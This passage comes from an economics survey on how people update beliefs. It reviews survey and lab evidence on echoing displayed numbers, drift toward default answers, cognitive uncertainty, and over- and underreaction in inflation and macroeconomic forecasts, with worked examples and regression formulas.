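Her measured learning rate is therefore τ + (1 − τ)r, which is higher than r unless r is 1. If r is 0.5 and τ is 0.4, the measured rate is 0.7. With a prior of 4% and a signal of 2%, she believes 3% but reports 2.6%, the same answer a Bayesian with more trust in the source would give. Even if she had known the figure beforehand and learned nothing, her measured rate would be 0.4.

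Unlike anchoring on a displayed number, drift toward a default also affects people who see no information. The table shows how both distortions affect the standard regression, which compares the slope of posteriors on priors between treated and control respondents. The calculations assume that the true learning rate is 0.5 and that the default affects only the second question, for instance because the first asks for a single number and the second for probabilities.

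| Distortion | Treated slope | Control slope | Estimated learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Echoing, τ = 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Drift toward a default, τ = 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

The control group corrects for the default but not for echoing, since its members have no number to echo. Without a control group, researchers would observe only the treated slope of 0.3 and could mistake either distortion for learning.

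Even with a control group, the correction fails if the information changes how much people rely on the default. If the information makes the question easier and τ falls to 0.2 among treated respondents, their slope is 0.4 and the estimated learning rate is 0.33, which is too low.

Showing every group a number, as in an active control design, does not remove echoing either. If r is 0.5, people who read a forecast of 3% should end up half a point above people who read a forecast of 2%, but with τ at 0.4, their answers differ by 0.7 points.

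### Asking again later

Cavallo, Cruces and Perez-Truglia (2017), in *Inflation Expectations, Learning, and Supermarket Prices*, looked for ways to distinguish learning from simply repeating a displayed number. They ran survey experiments in the United States, where inflation was low, and in Argentina, where it was high. Some respondents saw official-style inflation statistics, some saw price changes for individual supermarket products, and some saw both.

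Americans gave the new information more weight than Argentines did, which fits the later finding of Weber and colleagues that learning rates fall as inflation rises. People also gave considerable weight to supermarket prices even when they could see the statistics, which are a much better guide to overall inflation than the prices of a handful of products.

To check whether people were just echoing the number they had been shown, Cavallo and co-authors interviewed them again months later, when it was no longer on the screen, and also looked at related expectations, such as those about interest rates. Some of the effect on inflation expectations lasted, which echoing alone cannot explain.

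A follow-up survey can also provide an estimate of τ. Suppose the measured learning rate is 0.7 immediately and 0.5 a few months later. If echoing has disappeared and the learning has not faded, then

τ = (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4

But people also forget and hear other news. If the true learning rate was 0.6 at first and fell to 0.5, τ was only 0.25. The drop between the two surveys therefore tends to exaggerate echoing.

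Researchers can measure effects on related expectations without waiting. A respondent who has been shown an inflation rate of 2% has less reason to copy that number when asked about interest rates. However, if her interest rate expectation doesn't change, that doesn't prove she merely copied the number when asked about inflation, because she may see no connection between inflation and interest rates.

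### Cognitive uncertainty

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, argue that people rely on a default when they are unsure how to work out the right answer, a doubt they call cognitive uncertainty. This differs from uncertainty about the world. A person can be certain that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads without knowing how it will land.

In their model, a person deliberates and reaches a noisy estimate of the best answer. Because she knows it is noisy, she averages it with her default, the answer she would have given without thinking. The noisier her estimate, the more weight she gives the default, so τ depends on the problem as well as the person.

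In an urn experiment with two equally likely urns, a default answer of 50% equals the prior. Drift toward 50% and conservatism then predict the same answers, so no amount of data from the task can distinguish them.

Conservatism and drift toward 50% produce different answers when the prior is not 50%. The earlier household has a 20% prior for a recession and an indicator with 80% accuracy. After an all-clear, it reports 6% under Bayes' rule and 12% under conservatism with τ = 0.4. If it drifts toward 50% with the same τ, it reports 24%, so its stated risk of recession rises after good news.

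Enke and Graeber measured cognitive uncertainty with a single extra question. In their main belief experiment, 500 people recruited online in 2022 stated the chance that a computer had drawn some balls from bag A rather than bag B. The prior for bag A ranged from 1% to 99%. Participants then said how certain they were that the correct answer was within one percentage point of their own. Someone who was 70% certain had a cognitive uncertainty of 30%.

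Participants expressed some doubt about 93% of their answers. This measure of doubt is fairly stable, with a correlation of 0.68 when the same person faced the same problem twice. People with more doubt gave less consistent answers to repeated problems (correlation 0.30), so the measure reflects something about how they reached their answers.

In the less doubtful half of answers, the median was fairly close to Bayes' rule, while in the more doubtful half, people substantially overestimated low probabilities and underestimated high ones. Answers responded less to the correct probability in each successively more doubtful quarter of the sample. In Grether regressions, greater doubt was also associated with weaker responses to both the prior and the evidence.

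These are correlations, and people who doubt their answers may differ in other ways, so Enke and Graeber also made the problems harder without changing the correct answers. In one version, they replaced simple percentages with arithmetic expressions, such as "7 × 6 / 2 − 11" in place of 10. In another, the share of balls of the main colour varied randomly within ten percentage points of a known value. This doesn't change the Bayesian answer when the bags are equally likely.

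Both changes increased cognitive uncertainty and pushed answers further toward the middle. A model with a fixed τ, or fixed Grether exponents, predicts no change. The experiments do not establish that people deliberately fall back on a default, because the average answer would also move toward the middle if harder problems led more people to answer at random. Enke and Graeber accept either interpretation.

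They found the same pattern in forecasts. A thousand people estimated the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500 share index would be worth less than a given amount a year later. For $127, the historical frequency is 75%. People with more cognitive uncertainty gave answers closer to 50%, so they looked pessimistic about some amounts and optimistic about others.

The forecasting evidence is weaker because the historical frequency may not be the correct answer. A Bayesian who knows little about shares should consider a wide range of returns possible, which also brings many of her probabilities closer to 50%. The question asked people to judge only how well they had used their information, but some may instead have reported how little they knew about the stock market.

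### The same forecast in a harder format

Beckmann, Brunne and Heinrich applied the idea to inflation in *Inflation expectations and cognitive uncertainty*. In June 2020 they surveyed 1,036 US residents who had passed a short quiz on what inflation is. Each person stated an inflation forecast, saw one professional's forecast and ten-year forecasting record, and then answered again.

The researchers randomized the format of the forecast. One group saw a single number for the next twelve months, and a second saw four quarterly rates, which they had to combine. A third group read the annual forecast off a graph with awkwardly spaced axis labels, and a fourth read the quarterly rates off the same kind of graph.

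| Format | Weight on the forecast |
| --- | --- |
| One number | 0.86 |
| Four quarterly numbers | 0.77 |
| Graph of the annual rate | 0.62 |
| Graph of the quarterly rates | 0.47 |

Beckmann and colleagues represent the difficulty as extra noise in the signal. In the learning formula, extra noise lowers the weight on the signal and leaves people less certain afterwards. They found the lower weight, but when they asked respondents how often, in ten such predictions, their own answer would be wrong by more than one percentage point, the format had no detectable effect on this measure of uncertainty.

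Echoing could explain both results. It is easy to copy a single printed number, harder to copy four, and impossible to copy a number that appears only as a point on a graph. If echoing accounted for the whole difference between the single number and the annual graph, and nobody echoed the graph, then τ would be

(0.86 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.63

This is an extreme case, because reading an awkward graph takes effort and leaves some doubt about the exact figure. But the experiment cannot show how much of the difference comes from harder thinking and how much from having no number to copy.

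However, respondents revised less when the forecaster had a poor record, so they were not only copying the number they were shown.

### Defaults created by the answer format

If people rely on a default, changing the default should change their answers. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, tested this by changing the number of categories on the answer sheet without changing the event in question. He assumed that the default spreads probability equally over the categories, so it is 50% when people choose between "yes" and "no" and 25% for each of four options.

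In an urn experiment with 104 participants at the University of Fribourg, some problems had two urns, A and B. Others split urn B into two identical urns, B and C, which together were as likely as the original B. The correct probability of urn A stayed the same, but the default answer fell from 50% to 33%.

The same participants later estimated their chance of ranking first in a group of four. Half gave probabilities for "first" and "not first", and the other half gave a probability for each rank.

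Zihlmann also ran an experiment with 415 people in a Swiss betting pool for the 2022 football World Cup. For example, some gave one probability for "France wins or draw", while others gave separate probabilities for a win and a draw, which he added up. The last experiment used a Bundesbank survey of German households from June 2022. The usual questionnaire had ten ranges for inflation, two of them between −2% and 2%, while an alternative version had fourteen, with six between −2% and 2%.

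| Event | Default in the two formats | Average answer in the two formats | Implied τ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The computer chose urn A | 33% and 50% | 46% and 50% | 0.26 |
| Ranking first of four | 25% and 50% | 22% and 38% | 0.64 |
| Outcome of a football match | 50% and 67% | 54% and 62% | 0.45 |
| Inflation between −2% and 2% | 20% and 43% | 5.7% and 8.7% | 0.13 |

The answers rose with the default in all four settings. Compared with the average one-in-four chance of ranking first, participants looked clearly overconfident when they answered "first" or "not first", but not when they considered every rank.

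Payment did not remove the effect, since participants in all settings except the Bundesbank survey could earn more by being accurate. The effect on official inflation expectations was small in percentage points but half of the original estimate. Zihlmann suggests that the weight was low there because inflation was then close to 8%, and a rate below 2% seemed very unlikely.

The urn result is the clearest evidence of bias, because participants could see that splitting an urn changed nothing. In the Bundesbank survey, respondents may have taken the many narrow ranges around zero as a hint that the bank considered such rates plausible, and it would be reasonable to respond to that hint.

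### Correcting for the default

Zihlmann uses the difference between the formats to estimate the weight on the default and then to remove its influence:

τ = difference in average answers / difference in defaults

corrected belief = (answer − τ × default) / (1 − τ)

The corrected chance of ranking first is 15.5% in both formats, so the participants now look underconfident. About 16% later named "first" as their single most likely rank, which supports the correction.

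The correction also changes the Grether exponents in the urn experiment:

| Exponent | Reported beliefs | Corrected beliefs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Likelihood, χ1 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| Prior, χ0 | 0.60 | 1.04 |

Neither corrected exponent differs significantly from one. On these figures, the default accounts for about three fifths of the underinference and all of the base-rate neglect. But the experiment was small, and the corrected likelihood exponent of 0.87 could also reflect some real underinference.

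Zihlmann chooses τ to match the difference between the two formats' average answers, so the corrected averages must agree whether or not the model is right. He treats the fact that corrected beliefs no longer depend on the format as an important test, but it supports the method less than it seems to. A third format would provide a real test, because the τ from the first two would predict its average answer.

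He also compares how well reported and corrected beliefs predict events. In the betting experiment, the correction reduced the absolute error in predicting matches by about 16%, but this measure favors extreme forecasts. If a team has a 70% chance of winning, a forecaster who says 70% has an average absolute error of 42 percentage points, while one who says 100% has an average error of 30. Squared error, which is lowest on average when the forecast equals the true probability, showed no average improvement. On both measures, the correction brought forecasts closer to the bettors' own bets.

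In the urn experiment, where the right answers are known, the corrected belief was at least as close to the Bayesian one as the reported belief was in about 80% of cases. But the average error did not fall significantly, because the correction made some answers much worse. The correction applies the same τ to everybody, including people who never used the default and people who had confused the two urns.

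The formula can produce impossible values for individuals. For example, a participant who reports a 20% chance of ranking first in the "first or not" format gets a corrected belief of about −34%. The method is therefore better suited to group averages than to individual beliefs, and it may be least accurate for very likely or very unlikely events.

### Paying for accurate inflation forecasts

Most household surveys pay a flat fee, so a respondent loses no money by answering carelessly. *Incentivizing Inflation Expectations* (Drobot, Puzzello and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this affects people's answers. In September 2024, the researchers recruited 1,000 US residents online and divided them into four equal groups. Everyone gave a point forecast of inflation, read the forecasts of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee, and then assigned probabilities to ranges of inflation.

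One group received a flat fee. Another could win up to $10 for an accurate first forecast, with each percentage point of error halving the prize. Members of a third group won $10 times the probability they had given to the range that contained actual inflation. The fourth group faced one of these two prize rules, chosen at random.

The chance of a bonus had a large effect on the first forecasts. The average was 6.1% among people who could not win a bonus for their first forecast and 2.7% among those who could. Professional forecasters expected 2.1%. The two groups' medians were much closer, at 2.7% and 2.0%, so a good part of the difference in averages came from fewer extreme answers. Those who could win a bonus took longer, and 77% of them gave a whole number, compared with 91% of the others.

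They may also have looked up the answer. In a follow-up survey in March 2025, 15% of people offered a bonus for accuracy said they had consulted a source, compared with 8% of the rest. This difference seems too small to explain the whole effect. In the same survey, the typical distance between a person's point forecast and the mean implied by their own probabilities was 3.6 percentage points with the bonus and 9.8 without it. Earlier studies of paying for accuracy had mixed results. Roth and Wohlfart, for example, found no significant effect on beliefs about the risk of a recession.

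Payment changed learning rates much less. The rate was 0.915 in the flat-fee group and 0.037 higher among people who could earn a bonus only for their second forecast. It was 0.020 higher in the group that faced either rule, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Paying for the first forecast alone did not raise the rate.

Even the increase of 0.037 may not reflect learning. Under the payment rule for the second answer, respondents earn the most on average by putting 100% on the most likely range. Suppose a respondent believes there is a 60% chance of inflation between 2% and 4% and a 40% chance of inflation between 4% and 8%. Honest answers would earn her $5.20 on average, while putting everything on the lower range would earn $6. Her measured expectation would then fall from 4.2% to 3%, closer to the Fed's forecast, even though her beliefs had not changed. Drobot and colleagues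 acknowledge that the rule does not strictly reward honesty, and chose it because it is simple.

The rate of 0.915 is doubtful because everyone in the experiment saw the Fed's forecasts, so there was no control group. Suppose a respondent believes that inflation will be 3%, carelessly types 10%, reads a forecast of 2%, and then gives careful answers with a mean of 3%. Her perception gap is −8 percentage points and her revision is −7, so her measured learning rate is 0.875, even though her belief never changed.

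Drobot and colleagues used the follow-up survey, in which nobody saw a forecast, to estimate how much apparent updating comes just from changing the question. After subtracting that amount, they conclude that payment more than tripled the response to the Fed's forecasts. If an increase of only a few hundredths tripled the response, the forecasts must have accounted for very little of the 0.915 without payment.

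### How much the questionnaire can explain

In urn tasks, drift toward 50% could account for a large part of measured conservatism. In Edwards's poker-chip problem, the correct answer is 97%, but most people say 70% or 80%. Someone who knew the correct answer but gave the 50% default a weight of 0.26, as in Zihlmann's urn experiment, would say 85%. That would cover a little over half of the gap between 97% and 75%, the midpoint of the usual answers.

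A model with a default answer also fits some older data better than one with a fixed likelihood exponent. In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment with decks of cards, the implied exponent fell from 0.54 to 0.06 as the sample grew from 6 to 60 cards. To produce the same answers, the weight on a 50% default would only have to rise from 0.40 to 0.60.

However, a default of 50% cannot make people overreact when they start at 50%. Augenblick and colleagues found that people who start there do overreact to weak signals, and Ba and colleagues found overreaction with three or more equally likely bags. Those errors must come from something else, either how people judge evidence or some other feature of the task.

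In surveys, echoing the displayed number raises the measured learning rate, as do careless first answers unless a control group reveals them. A default answer can lower the rate if the information makes people rely on the default less. People may therefore have learned more or less than the measured rate implies.

The learning rates that Weber and colleagues estimated limit how much echoing there could have been, because the measured rate is at least τ. The rate was about zero among euro-area households in late 2022, so there could have been almost no echoing in that survey. It was 0.25 among American households a year earlier, so τ was at most 0.25. If τ had also been 0.25 in 2018, when the measured rate was 0.76, the true rate would still have been 0.68. This is a rough guide, because people may echo more when they have no firm opinion of their own, which was probably more common in 2018.

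Researchers face a trade-off when they choose the second question. If they ask for a point forecast, respondents can easily copy the number on the screen. Probabilities are harder to copy, but asking for them invites people to spread their answers evenly over the ranges. One solution is to ask for probabilities, include a control group that answers the same questions, and randomize the ranges, so that researchers can estimate the default answer within the survey.

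Researchers need separate checks to tell whether respondents learned from a displayed number or only echoed it. Eva and colleagues showed one group an irrelevant number, the rate of population growth. Answers that move toward such a number cannot reflect learning about inflation. Researchers can also randomize the stated accuracy of the source, which a respondent who only copies the number will ignore. They can then use a follow-up survey to see whether the new belief persists after the questionnaire.

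## Repeated forecasts by the same people

When the same person forecasts repeatedly, researchers don't know what she learned between forecasts, so they cannot calculate how much she should have revised. They can, however, later compare her forecasts with what happened. A Bayesian who understands how reliable her information is uses all of it, so nothing she knew when she made a forecast, including the size of her latest revision, should help to predict her error. If outcomes keep exceeding her forecasts after she raises them, she is not raising them enough.

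Like other tests that leave the likelihoods open, this one assumes that people are right on average about the signals they receive.

### Errors and revisions

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, turned the idea into a regression, which they published in a journal in 2015:

outcome − forecast = constant + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + error

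Both forecasts concern the same future period. A positive slope β means the forecast moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative slope means it moved too far.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko applied the regression to the average of many people's forecasts. Suppose all forecasters start from the same forecast, each sees her own noisy signal of the outcome, and each gives it a weight of w. If the noise is independent across forecasters, it cancels in the average:

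average forecast = w × outcome + (1 − w) × previous average forecast

Rearranging gives

outcome − average forecast = (1 − w)/w × average revision

For example, if everyone expected 2% inflation, the outcome is 4% and w is 1/2, the average forecast rises to 3%. The average revision and the remaining error are both one point, so the slope is 1.

The noise does not cancel for a single forecaster. She gives real news less than full weight, which leaves an error in the same direction as her revision. But she also partly believes the noise, which leaves an error in the opposite direction. With r as the Bayesian learning rate, the slope for individuals is

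individual slope = r/w − 1

The two effects cancel when w equals r, so a Bayesian's slope is zero. The table shows both slopes when r is 0.4.

| Weight on the signal | Slope, average forecast | Slope, individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 (underreaction) | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 (Bayes' rule) | 1.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 (overreaction) | 0.67 | −0.33 |

The average forecast moves too little in all three cases. Someone who could see every signal would know the outcome almost exactly, but each forecaster sees only her own and sensibly discounts it. A positive slope for the average therefore shows that people have incomplete information, but not that anyone is misusing it.

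N. Gregory Mankiw and Ricardo Reis proposed a different model that gives the same regression. In it, people update only occasionally but learn everything when they do. If a share λ of forecasters does not update in a given quarter, the slope for the average forecast is λ/(1 − λ).

### Estimates for the average forecast

Coibion and Gorodnichenko estimated a slope of 1.23, with a standard error of 0.50, for inflation forecasts in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1969 to 2010. In the model with noisy signals, this means that forecasters give new information a weight of 1/2.23, or about 0.45. In the model with occasional updating, it means that 55% of forecasters do not update in a given quarter, and that forecasters update every six to seven months on average.

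The theory makes the more specific prediction that the current and previous forecasts should have coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, because what matters is the revision, the difference between them. The estimates of 1.24 and −1.27 also fit this prediction. Past inflation, interest rates and oil prices also help predict the errors of the average forecast, but they lost most of their predictive power once the regression included the revision. Past unemployment kept its predictive power, which neither model explains.

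The slope varied with economic conditions. It fell through the volatile 1970s, reached its lowest point around 1983 and 1984, and rose as the economy became calmer. It also fell during recessions, and forecasters responded with little delay to the attacks of September 11, 2001. People would behave this way if they paid more attention when more was happening.

### Forecasts close to last month's figure

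Professional forecasts of monthly statistics appear to lean toward recent values. The anchored model implies a regression for this as well. If a forecast gives a weight of τ to last month's figure and the rest to the best available forecast, then on average

outcome − forecast = τ/(1 − τ) × (forecast − last month's figure)

Suppose employers added 120,000 jobs last month and the best forecast for this month is 200,000. With τ = 0.25, the published forecast is 180,000. The expected error of 20,000 is one third of the 60,000 gap between the published forecast and last month's figure.

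In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and its Effect on Market Prices* (2007; journal version 2009), Campbell and Sharpe found significant evidence of anchoring in average forecasts of many monthly economic statistics released from 1990 to 2006. Bond traders seemed to allow for the bias, because yields responded only to the part of each surprise that could not be predicted from the anchor.

*Economic forecasts, anchoring bias, and stock returns*, a later paper by Birz, Dutta and Yu, found the same bias in forecasts but reached a different conclusion about markets. Stock prices also reacted to the predictable part of the news. If that is right, stock investors made the same error as the forecasters or failed to notice it.

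Neither result shows that individual forecasters anchor, because both studies use average forecasts. Suppose every forecaster is a Bayesian whose prior is close to last month's figure and who has her own noisy information about this month. The average forecast then stays too close to last month's figure, and the regression slope is (1 − w)/w. Anchoring gives the same slope when τ = 1 − w, so a researcher needs individual forecasts to tell the two explanations apart.

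### Individual forecasters

In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) ran the regression on both kinds of forecast. They used the Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1968 to 2016 and the Blue Chip survey of large financial institutions from the 1980s on, each with about 40 participants at a time. Together the surveys provide 22 series of forecasts, mostly three quarters ahead, for variables such as growth, unemployment and interest rates.

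The slope for the average forecast was positive in 17 of the 22 series, and significantly so in nine at the 5% level. For individuals it was negative in 14 series, eight of them significantly. Some of the estimates are:

| Variable | Slope, average forecast | Slope, individuals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation (GDP price index) | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Inflation (consumer prices) | 0.29 | −0.19 |
| Nominal GDP | 0.56 | −0.22 |
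| Unemployment | 0.82 | 0.34 |
| Three-month Treasury rate | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| Ten-year Treasury rate | −0.02 | −0.19 |
| Federal government consumption | −0.43 | −0.59 |

For nominal GDP, the one-period model above implies that forecasters gave their signals a weight of 1/1.56, or 0.64, when the correct weight was 0.64 × 0.78, or 0.50. They therefore reacted about 28% too strongly, yet their average forecast moved too little.

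Overreaction is common in these data but far from universal. Individuals underreacted when they forecast unemployment and short-term interest rates. Evidence of overreaction in inflation forecasts is weak. The individual slope for the GDP price index is not significantly different from zero, and the slope for consumer prices is significant only at the 10% level. The 22 series also overlap, because several interest rates move together and four variables appear in both surveys.

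The individual data are also evidence against a literal version of occasional updating. On average, only about 5% of professional forecasters left their forecast for the GDP price index unchanged from one quarter to the next. If occasional updating explained the average slope, 55% would have done so.

Bordalo and colleagues explain the overreaction with a model called diagnostic expectations. It builds on Kahneman and Tversky's representativeness heuristic: news brings to mind the outcomes it has made more likely, and people then exaggerate the probability of those outcomes. With normal distributions, the forecast is

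forecast = Bayesian posterior mean + θ × (Bayesian posterior mean − prior mean)

If the prior mean is 4%, the Bayesian posterior mean is 3% and θ is 0.5, the forecaster predicts 2.5%. The anchored model gives the same forecast with a weight of −0.5 on the prior. In Kovach's framework, a negative weight on the prior can produce probabilities below zero. Diagnostic expectations avoid this by multiplying probabilities instead of averaging them. The forecaster is as certain as a Bayesian, whereas someone who overinfers in the Grether model becomes too certain. She starts the next period from the prior a Bayesian would have held, so her overreactions fade instead of building up.

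Bordalo and colleagues estimate that θ is about 0.5 on average, so forecasters react to news 50% more than they should. The model also predicts weaker overreaction for variables whose movements last longer, which matches the data. It cannot explain why forecasters underreact to news about short-term interest rates.

Wang (2021), in *How Do Agents Form Inflation Expectations?*, is less favourable to this model. The paper compares models with the uncertainty that households and professionals report, as well as with their forecasts and errors. The estimates for diagnostic expectations changed greatly with the features of the data that Wang fitted the model to. The estimates for the model of occasional updating were the most stable, with about a third of people updating each quarter. But that figure is hard to take literally for professionals, nearly all of whom change their inflation forecasts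 every quarter.

### Reporting noise and incentives

A negative slope for individuals could come from errors in the survey answers. If a forecaster types a number that is half a point too high, the mistake raises her measured revision and lowers her measured error (outcome minus forecast) by the same half point. Suppose she is a Bayesian whose true revisions have variance R, and each report contains an independent error with variance U. The slope is then

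−U / (R + 2U)

If a forecaster's true revisions have a standard deviation of one point and her reporting errors have a standard deviation of half a point, the slope is −0.17. Many estimates for individuals are about that size.

Bordalo and colleagues responded by pairing the error at one horizon with the revision at another, so that a single mistyped number no longer affects both. The slopes were still mostly negative. Isolated slips therefore cannot explain these slopes, but a careless judgment that shifts all of a person's forecasts in one quarter could. It is debatable whether such a judgment is a reporting error or a real mistake in updating.

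Forecasters may also report something other than what they believe. A forecaster who wants to tell clients a consistent story might choose her number to minimise

(outcome − forecast)² + α × (forecast − previous forecast)²

on average. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that her regression slope is then α, even if she understands the news perfectly. The average forecast would show the same slope, so average forecasts alone cannot distinguish a concern for reputation from incomplete information. They found similar results for consumers and for inflation expectations taken from financial markets, where this motive should matter less. The individual estimates are stronger evidence, since smoothing would make the individual slopes positive and most of them are negative.

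Other incentives can produce overreaction. In a contest where only the best forecaster wins, forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate their private information to stand out. But participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters also overreact, even though they are anonymous and gain no publicity from a bold forecast. Forecasters who fear errors in one direction more than the other would make forecasts that are too high or too low on average, but for most variables the average error is close to zero.

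Jeff Fuhrer, by contrast, found in individual data that people underreact to news and seem to anchor on long-run averages or other prominent values. He used American and European surveys of professionals and the Michigan survey of consumers. Bordalo and colleagues say part of his evidence is that professionals whose forecasts were far from the average later revise toward it. This revision need not be a mistake, since the survey publishes the average between rounds and a sensible forecaster would learn from it. When Bordalo and colleagues controlled for each person's earlier distance from the average, a forecaster's own revision still predicted her error with a negative sign. Whether researchers call a response an overreaction therefore depends on which piece of information they have in mind.

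### Slopes that change over time

Anyone who estimates a single slope over several decades assumes that people made forecasts the same way throughout. If a forecaster had a slope of 0.5 for twenty years and −0.5 for the next twenty, a regression on the whole period could give a slope of zero and make her look like a Bayesian.

Frydman and Stillwagon (2021), in *Market Participants Neither Commit Predictable Errors nor Conform to REH* (the rational expectations hypothesis), estimated separate regressions for 24 professional forecasters of inflation, each with more than 50 observations between 1969 and 2014. They found that the coefficients shifted over time. They therefore rejected all eight models they considered, including several versions of diagnostic expectations, because each implies a constant slope.

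They also show that the sign of the slope can mislead. Suppose the economy switches between two regimes, and forecasters know everything about its current state and the probability of a switch. The slope can then be positive if regimes tend to last and negative if they change often, even though the forecasters use their information correctly.

The slope for the average forecast can change under Bayesian updating, because the weight a Bayesian puts on news depends on how volatile the economy is. A change in an individual's slope is harder to explain, since a Bayesian who understands the economy should have a slope of zero in every period. Frydman and Stillwagon conclude that the economy changes in ways nobody can foresee and that forecasters change their methods in response. A forecaster can then make errors that look predictable afterwards but that she could not have predicted. Their result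 weakens the case for a stable tendency to overreact, including the estimate of θ = 0.5, more than it supports Bayesian updating. With 50 observations per person, a few unusual episodes, such as the oil shocks of the 1970s, could strongly affect where the slopes appear to change.

### Belief movement and uncertainty

The test that Augenblick and colleagues applied to sports bets and share options comes from earlier work on individual beliefs. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, consider someone who repeatedly reports the probability p of an event, on a scale from 0 to 1. Movement is again the sum of the squared changes in p, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p).

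The proof that a Bayesian's expected movement equals her expected fall in uncertainty takes one line of algebra. If a belief changes from p to q, then

movement − fall in uncertainty = (2p − 1) × (p − q)

A Bayesian with a belief of p expects q to equal p on average, so the right side averages to zero. The average is positive if beliefs tend to drift back toward 0.5 and negative if they tend to drift away from it.

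Suppose a person starts with a belief of 0.5, receives a signal that is right 80% of the time, and then learns the truth. Her uncertainty falls from 0.25 to zero, so her movement should average 0.25. If she is Bayesian, she moves by 0.3 after the signal, which contributes 0.3² = 0.09. When she learns the truth, she moves by another 0.2 if the signal was right and back by 0.8 if it was wrong. This second step contributes an average of 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16, which brings the total to 0.25.

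| Updating | Belief after a favourable signal | Movement at the signal | Movement at the truth | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 0.80 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.250 |
| Conservatism, τ = 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.032 | 0.174 | 0.207 |
| Overinference, χ1 = 2 | 0.94 | 0.195 | 0.180 | 0.375 |

The person who stops at 0.68 moves too little in total, but the test cannot detect her error from the first step alone. In that step, her movement and her fall in uncertainty are equal, at 0.032, because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 0.5. The error appears when she learns the truth, because her uncertainty then falls by 0.218 but she moves by only 0.174 on average.

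The test also does not show which updating rule produced an error. A person who underinfers with χ1 = 0.54 would also stop at 0.68 and have the same total. Too much movement could come from either overinference or base-rate neglect.

A single person's beliefs can be enough to reject Bayesian updating if they swing widely. A Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the truth will have a total movement above 2.69 less than 5% of the time, whatever news she receives. There is no matching lower limit. For example, a politician might have an even chance of reaching election day without a gaffe, and win if and only if he does. A Bayesian observer who sees no gaffe raises her belief that he will win slightly each day until it reaches 1, so her total movement is tiny.

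Testing inflation forecasts requires more data, because inflation has no natural limits. A forecast that swings between 1% and 9% may be reasonable for someone who thinks inflation could reach 1,000%. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected squared movement of a Bayesian's forecast equals the expected fall in the variance of her beliefs. A survey must therefore ask people how uncertain they are as well as what they forecast, as the New York Fed's survey does.

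They applied the test to a forecasting project in which 3,408 volunteers reported probabilities for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The volunteers made 593,218 assessments and were paid for taking part, but not for accuracy. Their beliefs moved 20% more than the fall in uncertainty justified, and 64% of the volunteers individually changed their beliefs too much.

Excess movement was partly a personal trait. Among people who made more assessments than average, excess movement in the first half of a year had a correlation of 0.71 with excess movement in the second half. A run of unusually surprising news would not by itself explain why the same people's forecasts kept moving too much.

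Random reporting errors also add movement, but to account for the whole 20%, they would need a standard deviation of 13 percentage points for a belief near 50%, which seems too large for slips alone. A constant pull toward a default answer of 50% would not explain the excess either, because it would make beliefs move too little in total. Base-rate neglect is a plausible cause, since it is common in urn experiments. Overinference is another, because most daily political news is weak evidence and people tend to overinfer from weak signals.

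Market prices and an algorithm's forecasts were closer to the benchmark. Prices for about 286,000 sporting events on the betting exchange Betfair moved 4.6% too much, after Augenblick and Rabin removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise. Forecasts of baseball games by a website's algorithm moved about 7% too little. Even a carefully designed statistical model can fail the test, so a failure can occur without psychological bias.

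### Household beliefs before and after the pandemic

Households stay in surveys for too short a time to support a Coibion–Gorodnichenko regression for each person. Gemmi and Mihet (2023), in *Household Belief Formation in Uncertain Times*, instead compare households within the same month. They use the New York Fed's survey from June 2013 to May 2023, with about 1,300 respondents a month, and focus on expected inflation three years ahead:

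this month's forecast = constant for the month + rigidity × last month's forecast + error

Rigidity is the weight a household puts on its old belief, or one minus the learning rate. The constant for each month absorbs news that every household received, so the researchers don't need to know what the news was or how inflation turned out.

Rigidity was 0.52 over the whole period, which means that households gave old beliefs and new information about equal weight each month. It was about 0.5 before the pandemic and fell to about 0.3 between March 2020 and February 2021. When inflation rose in 2021, rigidity returned to its earlier level and ended slightly above it. Households became much more uncertain at the start of the pandemic and stayed that way, so high uncertainty coincided first with low rigidity and then with high rigidity.

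The normal learning formula offers an explanation. Rigidity equals the noise variance divided by the sum of the noise and prior variances, so it falls when people are less sure of what they already believe and rises when they are less sure of the new information.

| Situation | Prior variance | Noise variance | Rigidity | Posterior variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
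| Old beliefs become unreliable | 9.3 | 4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| News becomes unreliable | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| News becomes more accurate | 4 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.2 |

People revise their beliefs more when they doubt what they previously believed and less when they doubt the news. Either kind of doubt leaves them more uncertain. Gemmi and Mihet argue that the pandemic made past experience a poor guide, and that information was less reliable in the later period.

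Rigidity fell more in states with stricter lockdowns, perhaps because people at home had more time to follow the news. But households in those states became less uncertain, as in the last row of the table, so lockdowns cannot explain why uncertainty rose overall.

Across households, a one-standard-deviation rise in the log of prior uncertainty lowered rigidity by about 0.1. Rigidity was higher where local newspapers wrote more about uncertain economic policy, which Gemmi and Mihet use as a measure of unreliable news. The result on prior uncertainty agrees with the survey experiments in which less certain people responded more to a fact, but neither distinguishes Bayes' rule from other updating rules. Studies of other expectations are less consistent. Gemmi and Mihet cite one on house prices in which people with more uncertain priors revised less, and two, on housing and jobs, that found no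 effect.

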